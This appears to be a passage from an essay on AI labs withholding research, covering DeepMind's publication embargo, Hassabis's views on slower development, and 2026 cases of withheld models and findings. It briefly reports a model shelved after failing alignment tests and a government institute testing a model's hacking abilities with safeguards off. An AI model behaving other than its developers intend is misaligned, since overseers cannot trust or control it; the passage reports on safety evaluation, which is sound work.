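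The Chinchilla paper would surely have counted as strategic, and a six-month wait would have delayed it from late March 2022 to late September. By then BigScience had finished training BLOOM and could not have added its extra text, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4. Meta began training LLaMA in December, so it would still have had about two months to adjust its plans. DeepMind had already taken almost a year to publish anything about Gopher, for reasons it never gave, so the embargo by itself is a modest change. The extra approvals probably matter more, because a paper that colleagues reject may never appear.

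A six-month delay in publishing can still be enough to protect a product. Hassabis has said the AI the public uses is perhaps three to six months behind what the laboratories have. If that is right, Google can often release a new method in Gemini before competitors read the paper.

Researchers said DeepMind had withheld work in which Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company does not block papers about security flaws. All these sources were anonymous, so it is hard to say how common the practice was. If DeepMind did withhold unfavourable results, that is worse than delaying them, because readers of the remaining papers would get too favourable a picture of Gemini. DeepMind's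 papers of 2021 and 2022 had included unfavourable results, such as Gopher's failure at algebra and the increase in Sparrow's bias.

DeepMind does not appear to have published the rules or any later change to them. The rules apply to generative AI, and DeepMind has continued to release scientific systems such as AlphaGenome, which predicts whether a genetic mutation is harmful.

In January 2026, Hassabis acknowledged the change in an interview with Albergotti (2026), *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. He said commercial pressure meant some research "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which was "a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable". Albergotti had often heard people at leading laboratories say that secrecy makes no difference because staff move between companies so quickly. Hassabis thought secrecy did slow the field down, and that this "may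 be a good thing".

This means secrecy might benefit society, but that doesn't seem to be the reason for the policy. A company trying to slow AI down would also keep new methods out of its own products. DeepMind reportedly withheld them from competitors, and all the large laboratories were building as fast as they could.

The rules may also have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the research firm Zeki showing that, of the people who had left in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent had gone to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers thought the tighter publication rules might have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The timing is consistent with this, but also with other explanations, such as Gemini's missed deadlines.

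### Hassabis on keeping AI in the laboratory

Hassabis has since said he would have preferred a slower path. In an August 2025 Guardian interview, which Fanatical Futurist (2025) reposted, he said that if the choice had been his, "we would have left it in the lab for longer" and used the time for more projects like AlphaFold, and perhaps for curing cancer.

The journalist Cleo Abram asked him about this remark in April 2026, and he gave a fuller answer, which the site Versolexis transcribed. Ideally, he said, the best scientists would have worked together on artificial general intelligence in something like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many European countries share. They would have made sure they understood each step before taking the next, even if this took a decade or two longer. In the meantime, people could have benefited from systems that each do a single job, such as AlphaFold.

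Hassabis also gave Abram a new explanation for why the laboratories had not released their chatbots earlier. He said language had turned out to be much easier than even optimists expected, and that he and his colleagues had thought it would take one to three more breakthroughs. He added that people who build a system see its faults so clearly that they don't realise others will find it useful anyway. On this account, DeepMind underestimated how useful its systems were, which is different from judging them too dangerous to release. The two explanations are compatible, because made-up facts are a reason to think a chatbot both unsafe and unsellable. Hassabis was speaking more than three years later, when someone else had already found the market and the misjudgment was easier to see.

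When asked what the world had gained from the faster path, Hassabis repeated much of the case OpenAI had made in 2022 for gradual release. He said that progress is quicker, ordinary people get to use very recent AI, and society can adjust in small steps instead of facing one large shock. He also said that developers can't fully understand their systems "until they're stress-tested by millions of people", however good their own tests are. The main loss was that everyone was now locked into a "ferocious" commercial race, with competition between the United States and China on top of it.

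These views are hard to reconcile. If it takes millions of users to reveal a system's faults, the scientists in his ideal laboratory would have spent up to 20 years building general systems without that information. Testing AlphaFold on the public would not have helped much, because researchers can't learn how people misuse a chatbot from a program that predicts protein shapes. He could answer that a single shared project, with no competitor to beat, could let users in slowly, but that is a reason to want less competition rather than to keep AI in the laboratory.

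Hassabis's ideal also depended on other companies, since DeepMind kept its language models in the laboratory and the race started anyway. The LessWrong *Book review* says that Hassabis had long hoped to unite the best AI developers in a single team, and that the founding of OpenAI in 2015 ended that hope. Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable. The reviewer is not convinced and blames particular decisions by Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

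Hassabis's advice about future systems has changed little. He told Perrigo in April 2025 that developers should deal with the risks ahead of time "rather than after the fact". But he now looks to governments for the restraint he once asked of other developers. In June 2026 he was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and wanted "smart regulation" that could keep up with them, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

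On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who was DeepMind's vice president of research when it announced Gopher. Hassabis became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* that two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said that nobody had forced him out and that he had found little satisfaction as a technology executive. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the laboratory had to work with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

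### What developers withheld in 2026

Developers still hold back some models and findings, but in different ways. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

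DeepMind never named a standard that Gopher or Sparrow had failed, so nobody could say what would have made them fit for release. OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 Astra as a product that had failed an inspection, and released a replacement to the public within about two months. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026), the company also now requires one review before researchers share a model with other staff and another before public release. By contrast, DeepMind's own teams had started building on Chinchilla as soon as it was ready. Google DeepMind has had written thresholds since May 2024, when it published a list of dangerous abilities that would call for extra precautions.

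Outside testers also have more access than in 2022, when the Stanford team behind HELM could not test Gopher even for accuracy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking abilities with the model's safeguards switched off. It concluded in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that the results supported OpenAI's rating of the model as "Critical".

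The closest parallel to the Chinchilla paper is a discovery about encryption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) did not name the algorithms and said the companies were withholding their methods. They had told the US government before the announcement.

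Hassabis had defended publishing Chinchilla's training rule partly on the ground that others already knew it. Anthropic and OpenAI had similarly each found weaknesses in encryption independently, but they decided together not to publish them. A joint decision avoids the problem of the most optimistic group deciding for everyone, at least between these two companies. The harm from publishing is also easier to foresee in this case, because a method for breaking encryption mostly helps attackers until people have replaced the weak algorithms, while a training rule helps careful and careless developers alike.

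The public can't check the cryptographic findings, just as it couldn't check Gopher's scores. But The Record (December 2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed the discovery was new and valid. DeepMind had no comparable outside body to vouch for its results in 2021, and it does not appear to have looked for one.
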